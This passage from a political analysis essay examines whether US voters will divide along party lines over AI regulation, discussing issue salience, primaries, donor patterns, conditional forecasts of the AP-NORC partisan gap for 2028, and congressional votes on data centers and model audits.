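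Low salience doesn't rule out a wide partisan gap, however. In the July poll, the environment and climate change were a top-two issue for only 6% of voters, and abortion and gun rights for 2% each, yet these are some of the most partisan issues in American politics. Voters can learn their party's position over many years and keep it even when other issues matter more to them. AI's low salience is therefore only a reason to expect sorting to be slow.

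An issue's salience can also rise suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. A serious AI accident could similarly turn a worry that few people act on into a leading issue within weeks. If Republican and Democratic leaders reacted differently, voters might divide as quickly as they did over COVID-19.

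### Primaries and campaign money

Primary elections can make a divided party more united. If politicians who disagree with their party about AI lose primaries, others will adopt the party's position to protect themselves, and voters will hear a more consistent message.

Climate change again provides an example. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, accepted climate science and proposed a carbon tax. He lost his 2010 primary runoff by 71% to 29%. But Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which many Republicans hated, so his position on climate can't explain the whole defeat.

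A clear case of this kind on AI is hard to find in the 2026 primaries. The largest contest, in New York City, was between two Democrats who both campaigned on AI safety. Some politicians faced milder penalties, such as the advertisements against Representative Trahan for negotiating with Republicans on preemption. Counting defeats would also miss politicians who change their position or retire because they expect to lose.

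Campaign money can have the same effect if each side's donors choose a different party. In 2026, the two largest AI groups disagreed about regulation, but both supported Democrats and Republicans. The newer populist groups mostly attacked Republicans, so this sign is closer to its threshold but hasn't reached it. Donors also give to whoever is in power. If AI companies give more to Democrats in 2027, the most likely reason is that Democrats run the committees, not that they have become the pro-AI party.

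### Three conditional forecasts

AP-NORC's question about pace is a good one to forecast because its 22-point partisan gap has room to grow or shrink. Each forecast is for the same question, asked the same way, in the fall of 2028. The probabilities are judgments based on the cue effects estimated earlier and the record of past issues.

If both parties stay divided, there is about a 70% chance that the gap will be between 15 and 30 points. Cues would mostly cancel out among Republicans. Democrats are closer to agreement, and repeated cues could move them by 4 to 7 points. News about AI would probably move both parties together, as it did on data centers.

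**If the parties take clear opposite sides**, there is about a 65% chance that the gap will exceed 30 points. Repeated cues from two united parties would add about 7 to 14 points to the present gap, taking it to between 29 and 36. Politically aware voters should account for most of the increase. The probability is only about 65% because climate change took a decade to divide voters this much. But if a crisis put AI in the news every day, the gap could pass 30 points within months.

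**If Republican leaders turn toward restriction**, there is about a 60% chance that the gap will fall below 15 points. In Barber and Pope's experiment around the 2018 midterms, a liberal position from Trump moved Republicans by 11 points if they cared very much about the issue and by 16 if they didn't care at all. If between 40% and 80% of Republicans heard him call for restrictions on AI, Republican opinion would therefore shift by about 4 to 13 points, leaving a gap of 9 to 18 points. This forecast depends on Trump taking part, because if only governors and senators changed sides, most Republican voters would still hear the opposite from the president.

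Warnings from Trump would also help to separate cues from the in-power effect, since the two predict opposite changes among Republicans.

### What the next Congress could reveal

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will choose which AI bills get a vote. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. E&E News reports in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* that he called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centers and described the bills before the committee as "not nearly enough."

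A vote on his moratorium would be a better test of unity among Democrats than among Republicans. Most Republicans would presumably oppose it, but business-friendly Democrats would rather attach conditions to data centers than pause them. A Democratic Rice index above 90 would mean that the party had largely settled its disagreement over data centers.

A vote on a bill that required outside audits of advanced models, without preempting state laws, would be the best test of whether the parties disagree about AI risk. Votes on earlier proposals were hard to interpret because of preemption, which meant that supporters of strict federal rules could vote either way. If a third or more of Republicans supported the audit bill, their party would still be divided. If nearly all of them opposed it, voters would get their first simple party-line cue on AI risk itself.

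Trump's reaction would affect how informative the vote is. If he vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, and every Republican who voted to do so would be publicly rejecting his position. If he supported it, Republican votes in favor could reflect loyalty to him as much as concern about AI.

The votes will probably make Democrats look more united than they are, because a majority party's leaders tend to avoid bills that split their members. Sponsor lists are less skewed, since any member can sign on to a bill whether or not it gets a vote. If Democrats and Republicans keep sponsoring the same AI safety bills through 2027, party-line votes on data centers will be a poor guide to what they think about losing control of AI.
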